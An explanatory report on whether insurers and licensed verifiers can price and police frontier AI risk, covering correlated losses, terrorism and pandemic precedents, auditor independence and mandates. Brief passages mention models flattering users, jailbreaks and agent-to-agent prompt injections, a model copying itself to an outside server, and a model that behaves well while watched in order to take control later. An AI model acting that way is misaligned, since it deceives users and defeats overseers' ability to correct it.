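Insurers can judge some AI systems well, most clearly driverless cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

That analysis is the company's own, but there is also evidence from insurance claims. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with the number expected from human drivers. They expected 78 property damage claims and found nine, and expected 26 injury claims and found two. Waymo helped with this study too, but claims are hard to hide because the other driver usually seeks compensation.

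An insurer can judge the safety of self-driving cars without understanding their software. It can count crashes per mile and compare the rate with that of human drivers. This works because miles are a natural unit of exposure and crashes are common, visible and easy to trace.

If five frontier labs each had a 1% chance of a disaster every year, the chance of ten years passing without one would be about 60%. If the true risk were ten times lower, that chance would be about 95%. A decade without a disaster would therefore do little to show which risk estimate was right, and by then the labs would have replaced their models many times.

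An insurer could measure some of a lab's risks much as car insurers measure crashes. When an AI agent sends a refund to the wrong person or a support chatbot invents a company policy, somebody usually notices and complains. Labs and their customers keep logs, so an insurer could count each agent's failures per million tasks and set premiums accordingly. AIUC-1 would be useful here because insurers could check over time whether certified agents produce fewer claims.

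Other risks fall in between. Criminals already misuse models, so there will be plenty of cases, but victims often can't tell that a model was involved. When someone claims that a chatbot encouraged self-harm, the product is known, but the parties dispute what caused the harm. Insurers could learn from both kinds of case if courts and reporting laws revealed the facts. Security against ordinary thieves also falls in between, because insurers have long experience of break-ins but not of what happens after someone steals a frontier model.

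Unlike car crashes, biological attacks and models escaping their developers' control are rare or have never happened. Losses from a single one could exceed all the premiums ever paid, and it may involve a model the insurer has never examined. Even Waymo's record, built over many miles, has similar gaps. In November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways because several had driven into a construction closure.

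## Can catastrophic and correlated AI losses be insured at all?

Insurers have a standard checklist for deciding whether they can cover a new kind of risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published it in 1982. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, reduce it to six criteria. Boilers do well on all of them, and catastrophes at frontier labs do badly on most:

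| Criterion | Steam boilers around 1880 | A catastrophe at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Yes | Partly, since terrorists and thieves choose when to strike |
| Someone can estimate their likelihood and size | Yes, from decades of explosions | No, there are no past cases and the models keep changing |
| Losses are independent | Mostly | No, labs share methods, suppliers and enemies |
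| The worst loss has a limit | Yes, a factory and its neighbours | No practical limit |
| Buyer and seller can agree on a premium | Yes, often $40 to $60 a year for a small plant | Doubtful |
| Insurance does not tempt the buyer to be careless | Inspectors could control this | Inspectors cannot yet judge many of the safeguards |

Everyday AI harms fit the criteria for insurability much better. Leung and colleagues think a chatbot's made-up answers meet all six. They rate the failure of a model shared by many businesses much lower, judging that it fails on independence, the size of the worst loss and price.

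The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, was more pessimistic when it scored generative AI as a whole in 2025. According to CSIS, it applied all nine of Berliner's criteria and found that generative AI clearly passed only one and clearly failed on maximum loss, average loss and how much the insurer can find out about the customer. The average loss is a problem because AI losses vary so much. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars when its chatbot invented a refund policy, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. But insurers can cover these risks separately, and one that covers only chatbot errors faces a much narrower range of losses.

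A risk can fail one of the criteria and still be insurable, depending on how likely and how large the losses are. Insurers cover hurricane damage even though the losses aren't independent, since one storm can wreck thousands of insured houses.

### What pooling does for boilers

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 boilers. Each has a 0.05% chance of exploding in a given year, the rate the British government gave Parliament in 1895. Suppose explosions are independent and each costs the insurer $1 million, an invented figure.

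Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 boilers, each with an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of exploding in a year, and each explosion costs $1 million. The insurer should expect five explosions a year, costing $5 million. To keep its chance of running out of money in any year to about 1 in 1,000, it must be able to pay $13 million, or 160% more than its expected claims. With a million boilers, it would expect 500 explosions and need to be able to pay for about 570, only 14% more than expected.

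Correlation takes most of this benefit away. For n policies of the same kind, the formula is:

effective number of independent policies = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two policies. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always have claims in the same years. If ρ is 0.1, the insurer's 10,000 policies give it only as much protection as 10 independent ones:

10,000 ÷ (1 + 9,999 × 0.1) = about 10

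However many policies the insurer sells, the effective number never rises above 1 ÷ ρ, which is 10 here.

Even a correlation of 0.1 can greatly increase the amount an insurer must be able to pay, as another invented example shows. An insurer covers 10,000 businesses that all use the same AI model. Each year there is a 0.5% chance that the model develops a serious fault, which costs about one in ten of the businesses $1 million each. There are no other losses. Each business still has a 0.05% chance of a loss, and the insurer still expects an average of five claims a year, but the correlation between any two businesses is about 0.1. In 199 years out of 200 there are no claims, and in the other year there are about 1,000. To cover all its claims in 99.9% of years, the insurer must be able to pay about 1,025 claims, compared with 13 if the losses were independent.

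Keeping that much money ready is expensive. Suppose the insurer's investors want a 10% annual return on it, and premiums cover that return plus expected claims. The insurer would charge $630 for each boiler and about $10,750 for each business that uses the model, although the expected loss is $500 in both cases. Few businesses would pay more than 20 times their expected loss.

A global insurer could charge less than this because it can use the same money to back other kinds of policy, which is how insurers manage to cover hurricanes. A hurricane in Florida, an earthquake in Japan and losses from a faulty AI model are unlikely to happen in the same year, so the same $1 billion can back policies against all three.

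Leung and colleagues think that a shared AI model is harder to insure than a hurricane, partly because insurers can roughly estimate a hurricane's damage from its wind speed but have no equivalent measure for a model's fault. A faulty model could also cause losses in Florida and Japan on the same day, which a hurricane could not.

### Why five labs make a poor pool

An insurer of frontier labs would have very few customers, and each could cause an enormous loss. Suppose five labs each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $100 billion loss, and suppose for now that the losses are independent. (Both numbers are invented.) The expected loss is $5 billion a year, but in a given year the insurer has a 95% chance of paying nothing and a 5% chance of paying $100 billion or more. To cover its claims in 99.9% of years, it needs $100 billion, or 20 times its expected claims, compared with 2.6 times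 for the insurer of 10,000 boilers.

The insurer can't save up this money from premiums. If it collected $5 billion a year and spent none of it, it would need 20 years to reach $100 billion, and there is a 63% chance that at least one lab would have a disaster before then.

Investors would have to put up the $100 billion at the start. If they wanted a 10% annual return, the labs would pay $15 billion a year between them, or $3 billion each. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in a single quarter of 2026, so the largest labs could afford this.

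But nobody knows whether the chance is 1%. If it is 5%, the expected loss is $25 billion a year and the investors will probably lose their money. If it is 0.1%, the labs are paying 30 times their expected loss and would rather go without insurance. One disaster would also use up the whole fund, leaving the other four labs without cover until somebody raises another $100 billion.

Correlation makes this worse. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the five labs would diversify like fewer than two independent ones.

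### Why AI losses would arrive together

Thousands of businesses build their products on a few models. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of deployments. In 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and even reinforce some people's delusions, and the company reversed it about a week later. Human employees also make mistakes, but a model update can change behavior at many businesses at once, which no single change to human employees would do.

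Different labs' models also share flaws, because labs build them in similar ways. Researchers have found "universal" jailbreaks, prompts that get past the safeguards of many models. They have also built prompt injections that spread from one AI agent to the next, like a computer virus. Once somebody publishes such an attack, criminals can copy it with little effort. So far these attacks have been demonstrations, and Trout and colleagues know of none that has caused a major loss.

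Agents can also trigger bad behavior in each other. In early 2023, users persuaded Microsoft's Bing Chat to play an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out again. This did little harm, but a similar loop among agents that move money could do much more.

Insurers can face many AI-related losses at once even when no model malfunctions. Anthropic's Mythos models can find unknown security holes in every major operating system and web browser. If criminals obtained such a model, the risk would rise for every customer of every cyber insurer. A court ruling can have a similar effect by making many companies liable for something they had thought was safe. Unexpected changes in the law helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

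Trout and colleagues also give some reasons for optimism. AI providers run several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways. Most companies that build AI products have a backup provider, and developers fix flaws quickly. A backup is most useful when a model stops working, because everybody notices, and less useful when the model keeps working but gives subtly bad advice.

AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But he told the *Financial Times* that they can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. If 10,000 businesses lost $1 million each, the total would be $10 billion, or 20 times a $500 million loss.

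For now, insurers mostly avoid catastrophic and correlated AI losses by excluding large failures at the company that supplies the model and limiting AI policies to tens of millions of dollars. Leung and colleagues examined 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that covered a failure spreading across many insurers' customers. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) warns that without such limits or some public support, a broad promise to pay can fail when many victims need the money.

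A large AI disaster could also shrink the funds that insurers use to pay claims. Insurers invest these funds, and AI companies have produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT came out. If a disaster made investors lose faith in AI, insurers' investments would lose value just as the claims came in.

### Is there enough money?

Trout puts the practical limit of commercial cover for a single company at about $20 billion. The largest individual policies, such as those for airlines, are in the low billions, so a company would need several policies to reach $20 billion. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones.

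The industry as a whole has much more money than that. American property and casualty insurers, which cover damage and liability, have a surplus of around $1.1 trillion. Gallagher Re's *Reinsurance market report results for half year 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's reinsurers have a record $688 billion. That includes $147 billion from outside investors, such as buyers of catastrophe bonds, according to Artemis' *Alternative capital rose 9% in H1’26 to record $147bn* (2026). Wells' *Record $790bn reinsurance capital underpins softer mid-year renewals* (2026) reports a higher estimate of $790 billion from Aon.

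However, this money already backs other policies. Trout roughly estimates that American property and casualty insurers have sold policies with total limits of $30 trillion to $45 trillion. Each dollar of surplus therefore backs about $27 to $41 of cover, which works only because most policyholders never claim. Natural disasters alone should cost insurers about $105 billion worldwide in 2026, according to S&P Global's *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control*.

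Past disasters and official scenarios give some idea of how large the losses could be. The US Treasury has modelled a terrorist attack on nuclear power plants that would cost over $240 billion, as Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) report. Lloyd's of London has imagined a cyberattack that would cost the American economy $1.1 trillion over five years. The table compares these losses with Aon's figure for reinsurers' capital:

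| Event or scenario | Cost to the United States | Compared with $790 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | about $150 billion in 2026 dollars | 19% |
| Treasury's nuclear plant attack | over $240 billion | over 30% |
| Lloyd's cyberattack | $1.1 trillion over five years | 1.4 times |
| Covid-19 | about $20 trillion in 2026 dollars | 25 times |

These figures include lost economic output, much of which a court would never order a lab to pay. Insurers' exposure can be far smaller. One 2023 estimate put insured losses from American cyberattacks at $30 billion for a year so bad that it comes once in 250 years. That is less than 3% of the cost of the Lloyd's scenario, although the two estimates don't describe the same event. Insurers would survive such an attack largely because most of the losses would be uninsured.

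A $100 billion AI disaster would not bankrupt the world's insurers, because they pay about that much for natural disasters in an ordinary year. They don't cover it because they don't want to stake so much on a single risk they can't estimate. They couldn't pay for a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 even if they were willing to cover it.

### Terrorism before and after 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but Trout says American insurers hardly reacted to them.

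The attacks of 11 September cost insurers $32.5 billion, more than any previous event. Insurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

This retreat halted major building projects and grounded aircraft, because many bank loans required the borrower to have insurance. Trout and colleagues attribute only $56 billion of the attacks' $150 billion cost to deaths and destroyed property. They blame most of the rest on fear, which changed how people spent their money, and think the loss of insurance made things worse. They worry that an AI disaster could set off a similar retreat, leaving companies unable to get the cover they need to keep using AI.

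Terrorism insurance recovered after 2002, when a federal law required certain insurers to offer it and committed the government to sharing very large losses. Carpenter and colleagues point out that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, and that terrorism insurance is now a thriving business. That is a good reason not to dismiss AI insurance too soon. But insurers had government backing when they returned, so the recovery doesn't show that they could have covered the largest attacks alone.

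Every year the Treasury also describes in detail a terrorist attack that has never happened, and insurers estimate what it would cost them. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI.

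Asking insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical AI attack would be a cheap way to find out which policies would have to pay. An insurer that discovered it could lose $5 billion might lower its limits or buy more reinsurance. But to set a premium, insurers would also need to know how likely the attack is, which this exercise doesn't estimate.

### Who was ready for the pandemic?

Covid-19 affected different kinds of insurer very differently. Trout reports that life insurers coped fairly well. They had studied past epidemics and expected a pandemic at some point, and regulators in some countries made them hold capital for one. They were probably also lucky that Covid-19 mostly killed older people, who tend to have less life insurance.

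Business-interruption insurers, who cover the income a company loses when it has to close, did badly. They hadn't expected governments to shut down whole economies for months. Many also believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed.

Trout concludes from cases like these that insurers are good at pricing "known unknowns", risks they recognize but can't measure precisely, such as reactor accidents, major cyberattacks and pandemic deaths. He thinks insurers fail with "unknown unknowns", risks they haven't thought of at all, such as the September 11 attacks or the effect of lockdowns on businesses. He adds that governments and markets didn't foresee these either.

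Some evidence supports this. Nuclear insurers in the 1970s were more realistic about accidents than the government's experts, and life insurers were better prepared for Covid-19 than most institutions. But it is easy to call a risk unknown after a disaster, and two of the failures Trout cites don't fit that label very well.

The first is terrorism. In 1992 and 1993 the Provisional IRA set off two large bombs in the City of London. As CSIS recounts, reinsurers then stopped covering terrorism in Britain, and the government had to help set up a pool to replace them. American insurers therefore had eight years' warning that terrorism could drive insurers out of a market. They knew about the risk and still covered it without charging for it, though they may not have imagined an attack as large as the one in 2001.

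The second is business interruption. Those insurers had clearly thought of pandemics, since they tried to exclude them, and they lost money partly because they wrote the exclusion badly.

The successes are also partly due to policy limits, which cap what nuclear and cyber insurers pay in the worst disasters. It also helped that life insurers had records of past epidemics and nuclear insurers had their own engineers.

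Insurers will probably charge a lot to cover the risk that someone uses AI to make a biological weapon or that people lose control of a model, keep their coverage limits low, and still not know whether the price is right. They already know about both risks, so by Trout's rule they should be able to price them reasonably well, but they have no equivalent of the epidemic records or the reactor engineering. Even if they are right about the dangers they have listed, the loss might come from one they haven't.

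### When nobody is left to claim

Even perfect pricing would leave out losses above the policy limit. Suppose a lab has a policy with a limit of $2 billion, and courts would make it pay in full for any harm it causes. Here is what four invented safeguards would be worth each year:

| What the safeguard does | Expected saving for the public | Expected saving for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Halves a 1% chance of a $2 billion accident | $10 million | $10 million |
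| Halves a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster | $500 million | $1 million |
| Limits that $1 trillion disaster to $10 billion | $990 million | nothing |
| Halves a 0.1% chance of human extinction | more than any sum of money | nothing |

The insurer and the public agree about the first safeguard but disagree more as the disasters get larger. The insurer would pay nothing after human extinction, so that risk adds nothing to the premium. A lab with a 10% chance of killing everyone would pay the same premium as a lab with no such risk, if both were equally likely to cause smaller accidents.

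Trout accepts that no commercial insurer can cover extinction. He replies that extinction may have some of the same causes as smaller catastrophes, so a lab that prevents the smaller ones will also make extinction less likely.

In some cases, precautions against ordinary losses could plausibly also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Good security makes it harder for criminals to steal a model for fraud and for terrorists to steal one to design a virus. A lab that monitors its models well enough to catch one copying itself to an outside server has a better chance of stopping a more dangerous model that tries the same thing. An insurer that covers losses from stolen data and runaway agents would want both precautions, even if it ignored the risk of extinction.

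Even if ordinary losses and catastrophes share a cause, an insurer will pay no more for a safeguard than the safeguard saves on ordinary claims. Suppose better monitoring costs $50 million a year, reduces covered losses by $10 million and also halves the risk of extinction. Neither the insurer nor a lab that looks only at its premium would buy it.

The law could make smaller accidents more expensive. Trout and colleagues mention Weil's proposal to increase punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, when an accident could easily have been far worse. If one in every 1,000 accidents of some kind would become a $10 trillion disaster, the extra damages for each of the others would be about $10 billion. That would give the lab and its insurer a much stronger reason to prevent such accidents, but it is half of the $20 billion that Trout thinks a company can insure. A court would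 also have to decide how close the accident had come to disaster. If one in 100 such accidents would become a disaster, the damages would be $100 billion, far more than anyone would insure.

Trout's reply also fails when the worst disaster has no smaller version. A model with the goal of taking control might behave well while people could still stop it. It would cause few accidents and claims, so the insurer would charge the lab a lower premium.

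Preventing small accidents can make a large one more likely. A lab with fewer claims and a cheaper policy may feel safe enough to release stronger models sooner. It may also train a model to avoid the mistakes customers notice without fixing their cause. Claims would then fall, the insurer would think its inspections were working, and there would be fewer warnings of the underlying problem.

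## Would inspectors who answer to insurers be independent?

A lab that chooses its own safety inspector can choose a lenient one. Weil makes this objection to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license to certify AI developers. He compares them to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers of securities paid the agencies for ratings and could shop around, so an agency that graded strictly risked losing business.

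An insurer also wants the lab's business, but it may have to pay for the harm if it clears a dangerous lab. Weil cites as a precedent Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American product tester, which fire insurers backed from 1894 because they paid when bad wiring burned a building down. Manufacturers now pay UL for its tests, which looks like the same conflict of interest. Weil thinks this still works because people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it would burn, so they want the test to be strict. But much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who never bought anything from the lab.

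### The case for licensed verifiers

Supporters of IVOs point out that legislators know less about frontier models than the labs do, and that a rule written this year may be useless next year. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed that governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways of achieving them. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has argued for a version he likens to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom, which says it takes no money from corporations, turned the idea into model legislation.

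Supporters also argue that the government can address the conflict of interest by revoking the licence of any verifier that is too lenient. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, shows how this might work. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would see unredacted records and report to the government and the lab at the same time, at least every six months. If a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophe, the IVO would lose its licence, unless it had reported the problem and the lab had ignored its advice.

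Checking a sample of the verifiers' work takes fewer experts than doing all of it, so Weil goes too far when he replies that a government able to second-guess their technical judgments would hardly need verifiers. His argument about money is stronger. The bill makes IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes at the labs they assess, except when their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. An IVO that wrongly cleared a lab could lose its licence but would almost never have to pay the victims.

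Losing a licence could still hurt a verifier more than paying a claim would hurt an insurer. A small verifier would go out of business, while a global insurer could survive a $300 million claim. But an official has to decide to revoke a licence, perhaps against pressure from a powerful lab, whereas the victims' lawyers will seek payment from the insurer whether or not any official acts.

So far, states have adopted weaker versions of the IVO model. An early draft of California's SB 813 would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the verifiers would also have audited their own independence. Weil objected that such legal protection encourages a lab to do only what earns the protection.

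He wrote in July that the bill had failed, but in September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a version without the presumption. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require anyone to hire an IVO. A court can consider an audit as evidence but does not have to accept its conclusion. California has until January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. Newsom published a roadmap for the new laws in November, and Fathom (2026) says the roadmap reflects many of its recommendations.

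A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. Illinois has gone further and requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. Connecticut has a pilot scheme with up to five approved verifiers (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own audit requirements on catastrophic risk, but as of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on it since its referral to committees in July.

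### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on who should pay an inspector comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

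The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. Each of these plants got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants stayed under the old rules.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants they audited then cut pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

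This strongly supports Weil's diagnosis, because the two groups of plants differed only in how their auditors were chosen, paid and supervised. The trial changed all three at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. The trial also shows that auditors can become more honest without an insurer.

The same methods could make IVOs more independent. Brundage and colleagues want rules that stop labs from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods before people move between labs and auditors. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would use government-approved standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators.

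Current laws and bills adopt little of this. SB 813 forbids an IVO to accept a fee that depends on its findings, but an auditor paid a flat fee still knows it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. The FRONTIER Act lets the government order a fresh assessment to check an IVO's findings, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but it leaves the choice of IVO to the lab.

However, a lab that buys insurance voluntarily also chooses its insurer and pays the premium, so the only safeguard is the insurer's risk of losing its own money. Repeating a measurement is also a better check on chimney emissions than on AI models, because two competent, honest evaluators can disagree about how dangerous a model is.

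### How an insurer can profit without making anyone safer

An insurer pays when its customer is liable, so it can save money by reducing either the harm or the liability. In the earlier example of a lab with a $300 million policy, a safeguard that halved the chance of disaster was worth $50 million a year to society but only $450,000 to the insurer. Legal advice that halved the chance of losing the lawsuit would save the insurer the same $450,000, so the insurer will prefer the advice if it is cheaper, even though it would prevent no harm and leave more victims unpaid.

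Trout lists examples from critics of insurance, including insurers that encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. The closest precedent for AI comes from cyber insurance, where insurers' lawyers sometimes discourage investigators from writing things down.

Weil wants the law to make insurers disclose their risk assessments and to hold them liable for false ones. This would help outsiders, but it would also give insurers a reason to make their findings vague. For example, an inspector might write that a lab's safeguards against biological misuse fail one time in ten. If the lab does nothing and an attack follows, victims can use that report to prove negligence, and the insurer pays. Liability for false assessments may not prevent vague ones, because a vague assessment is hard to prove false.

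Even an honest insurer need not be strict. Suppose it charges $24 million a year for the $300 million policy and correctly concludes that there is a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that uses up the whole limit. It expects to pay $6 million a year, which leaves $18 million for inspectors, capital and profit. A large insurer might accept that even if the disaster would cost the public $10 billion, which makes the expected harm $200 million a year.

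An insurer may also understate risks on purpose to win business. Trout's list includes insurers that charged too little to gain market share. Disasters at frontier labs would be rare, so a lenient insurer could earn premiums for years before anyone discovered the problem. An underwriter whose bonus depends on this year's sales might have left by then.

People outside the policy have little power to object. An insurer normally owes confidentiality to its customer and has no general duty to protect strangers. In 1964 the Illinois Supreme Court let workers injured in a hoist accident recover damages from an insurer that had inspected carelessly, but Illinois then changed its law to protect insurers, and other states have passed similar protections. A reasonable argument for these protections is that insurers afraid of such lawsuits might stop inspecting. But they leave the public with no more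 recourse against a careless insurer than the FRONTIER Act would give it against a careless IVO.

### Ships and the inspectors their owners can switch

Shipping has relied on private inspectors since 1760, when insurers who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a society to grade ships so they could tell which were fit to insure. Shipowners disliked some of its grades and started a rival register in 1799. The two merged in 1834 under a committee of insurers, merchants and shipowners. The organization, now called Lloyd's Register, came to depend on fees from the owners whose ships it surveyed.

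Classification societies such as Lloyd's Register write technical rules for ships and inspect the ships throughout their working lives. Insurers usually require a ship to stay "in class", and many governments let the societies carry out legally required surveys. The shipowner chooses and pays the society, so a system that insurers set up to protect themselves developed much the same conflict of interest that Weil sees in IVOs.

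In 1986 a ship called the *Nicholas H* developed cracks in its hull while carrying cargo across the Atlantic. A classification society's surveyor first called for permanent repairs, which would have meant a costly stay in dry dock. The owners objected, and he accepted temporary ones. The ship sank about a week later, and the cargo's owners sued the society. In 1995 Britain's highest court ruled that the society owed them no duty of care.

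Owners have also used their freedom to switch societies. The tanker *Erika* moved from the French society Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA in 1998. It broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts later convicted RINA over the pollution, so a society can sometimes be held responsible for harm to outsiders.

The industry has tried to make switching societies harder to abuse. The leading societies agreed to pass on a ship's records when it switches, and to make the owner complete overdue repairs first. Some marine insurers stopped relying on a society's approval alone and began to send their own surveyors to older ships. Port authorities also inspect foreign ships, detain dangerous ones and publish results that show which society had approved each ship.

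These cases show how the system fails but not how often. Shipping has become much safer over the past century, with classification societies doing much of the inspecting, so inspectors clearly have some value even when owners can switch them. But both insurers and governments found it necessary to check the societies' work.

An AI insurer would face a similar choice. Weil suggests it could hire an independent firm to evaluate the lab. If the insurer picks and pays the firm, the firm has a reason to protect the insurer's money. If the insurer accepts a certificate from a firm that the lab picked, it relies on the arrangement that failed with the *Erika*. If a lab changes insurers, the new insurer should see the old one's findings, but confidentiality could prevent that.

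### After the inspector finds danger

An honest finding is only useful if somebody can act on it. The table compares an insurer's powers with those the government would have under the FRONTIER Act, as the bill and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describe them:

| Response | Insurer | Government under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Make the danger expensive | Raise the premium | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
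| Require a fix | Make it a condition of cover | Order an assessment, or set conditions for lifting an emergency order |
| Stop the activity | Cancel or refuse cover | Suspend development, release or internal use |
| Warn other people | Usually bound by confidentiality | Make the lab publish a redacted report |

The insurer does have an advantage in speed, since it can refuse to renew a lab's policy on a hunch. To suspend a model, the Secretary of Commerce would need evidence of an "imminent catastrophic risk" and would have to justify the order if the lab asked for a hearing. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Many dangers would worry an insurer but not be imminent enough to justify an order.

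But refusing cover stops a lab only if the lab can't operate without insurance. No law requires frontier labs to have this cover, and the largest have enough money to pay most claims themselves. A lab that needed a certificate of insurance to satisfy its business customers could probably buy a small, ordinary policy from another insurer. Cancellation might embarrass the lab, especially if investors heard about it, but it wouldn't force the lab to stop running a model.

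Cancelling a lab's policy could even make oversight worse. The insurer's inspectors would leave, and the insurer would no longer have money at stake in what the lab did next. If its contract required secrecy, it might be unable to tell anyone why it had left. When the British boiler insurer dropped its worst customers, some of them kept using defective boilers.

An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A law could put the same duty on insurers, which would make a cancellation much more useful to the public. But as long as insurance remained voluntary, the duty would give labs another reason to avoid insurers that inspect carefully.

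### Does private inspection leave governments ignorant?

One advantage, according to Weil, is that a government could supervise insurers without any expertise in AI. It would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay their claims, which insurance regulators already know how to do. This is cheaper than building a new agency. But Weil also wants "targeted public oversight" of the extreme risks that premiums don't reflect. Officials would need a great deal of AI expertise for that, and they wouldn't gain it by checking insurers' accounts.

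Public rules have sometimes built on private inspection. Trout, Dattani and Kvist point out in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that American insurers set up their car-safety institute in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted. American boiler insurers supplied specifications and trained inspectors that states later used.

Private insurers and inspectors have sometimes delayed government rules and sometimes helped to write them. American car and boiler insurers published much of what they learned and helped governments write rules. British boiler associations also published their findings, but they lobbied against compulsory inspection for decades. Congress was slow to require reports of cyberattacks, partly because officials hoped insurers would collect the data. Cyber insurers kept most of their knowledge to themselves, which left officials with less to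 build on.

California has already given up one chance to build public expertise. Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. Legislators removed the commission on 24 August, along with the state's power to set its own standards, and the software trade group BSA welcomed the change. A state agency must still decide who qualifies as an IVO, so it will need some expertise of its own. The FRONTIER Act would put a new official in charge of licensing IVOs, with expert panels to advise on particular risks.

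Governments would also have to compete with insurers and verifiers for the few people who can evaluate a frontier model. Some of the people insurers and verifiers hire might later join the government with useful experience.

### A small circle

The people who would inspect, insure and regulate frontier labs often already know each other. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sits on the board of the evaluator METR and used to be its chief operating officer. The company's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to be a product lead at Anthropic and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Dattani and Kvist disclose these roles in the article they wrote with Trout.

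*Frontier AI Auditing* brings together many of the same people. Its authors include Weil, Ball, Trout and Dattani, as well as staff from METR, Apollo Research, Fathom and UL Solutions, UL's commercial arm. The paper says its listed authors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Still, the leading advocates of insurance and of licensed verifiers have worked on the same proposal, along with evaluators that either system might employ.

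None of this shows that anyone has softened a finding. In a field this new, most people with relevant experience will have gained it at the same few organizations, and excluding them would leave very few competent inspectors. But if the company arranged cover for Anthropic and relied on METR's assessment, its chief executive would be a former employee of the lab and its co-founder would help govern the evaluator. Other insurers could reasonably ask for a second opinion, and they might struggle to find a qualified evaluator with no connection to the company, Anthropic or METR.

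## Could mandates, mutual insurers or public backstops close the gaps?

No American law requires frontier AI labs to carry insurance against catastrophes, so a lab that dislikes an insurer's inspectors can go without insurance. A mandate is the obvious remedy, but it could fail if insurers refused to sell coverage, if labs self-insured, or if courts never made labs pay for the harm they caused.

### Two kinds of mandate

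Trout contrasts a good mandate with a bad one, which is broad and shallow. The bad mandate requires many AI developers, and many businesses that use their models, to carry about $100 million of liability cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers may exclude catastrophes, and a lab may buy its policy from its own captive insurer.

Trout expects several insurers to compete to sell these policies, keep prices low to win customers, and learn about the risk as claims come in. That is a reasonable way to learn about chatbot errors, but nobody would study catastrophes that the policies excluded. The largest companies would satisfy the law through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. Google's parent company and Microsoft already own captives.

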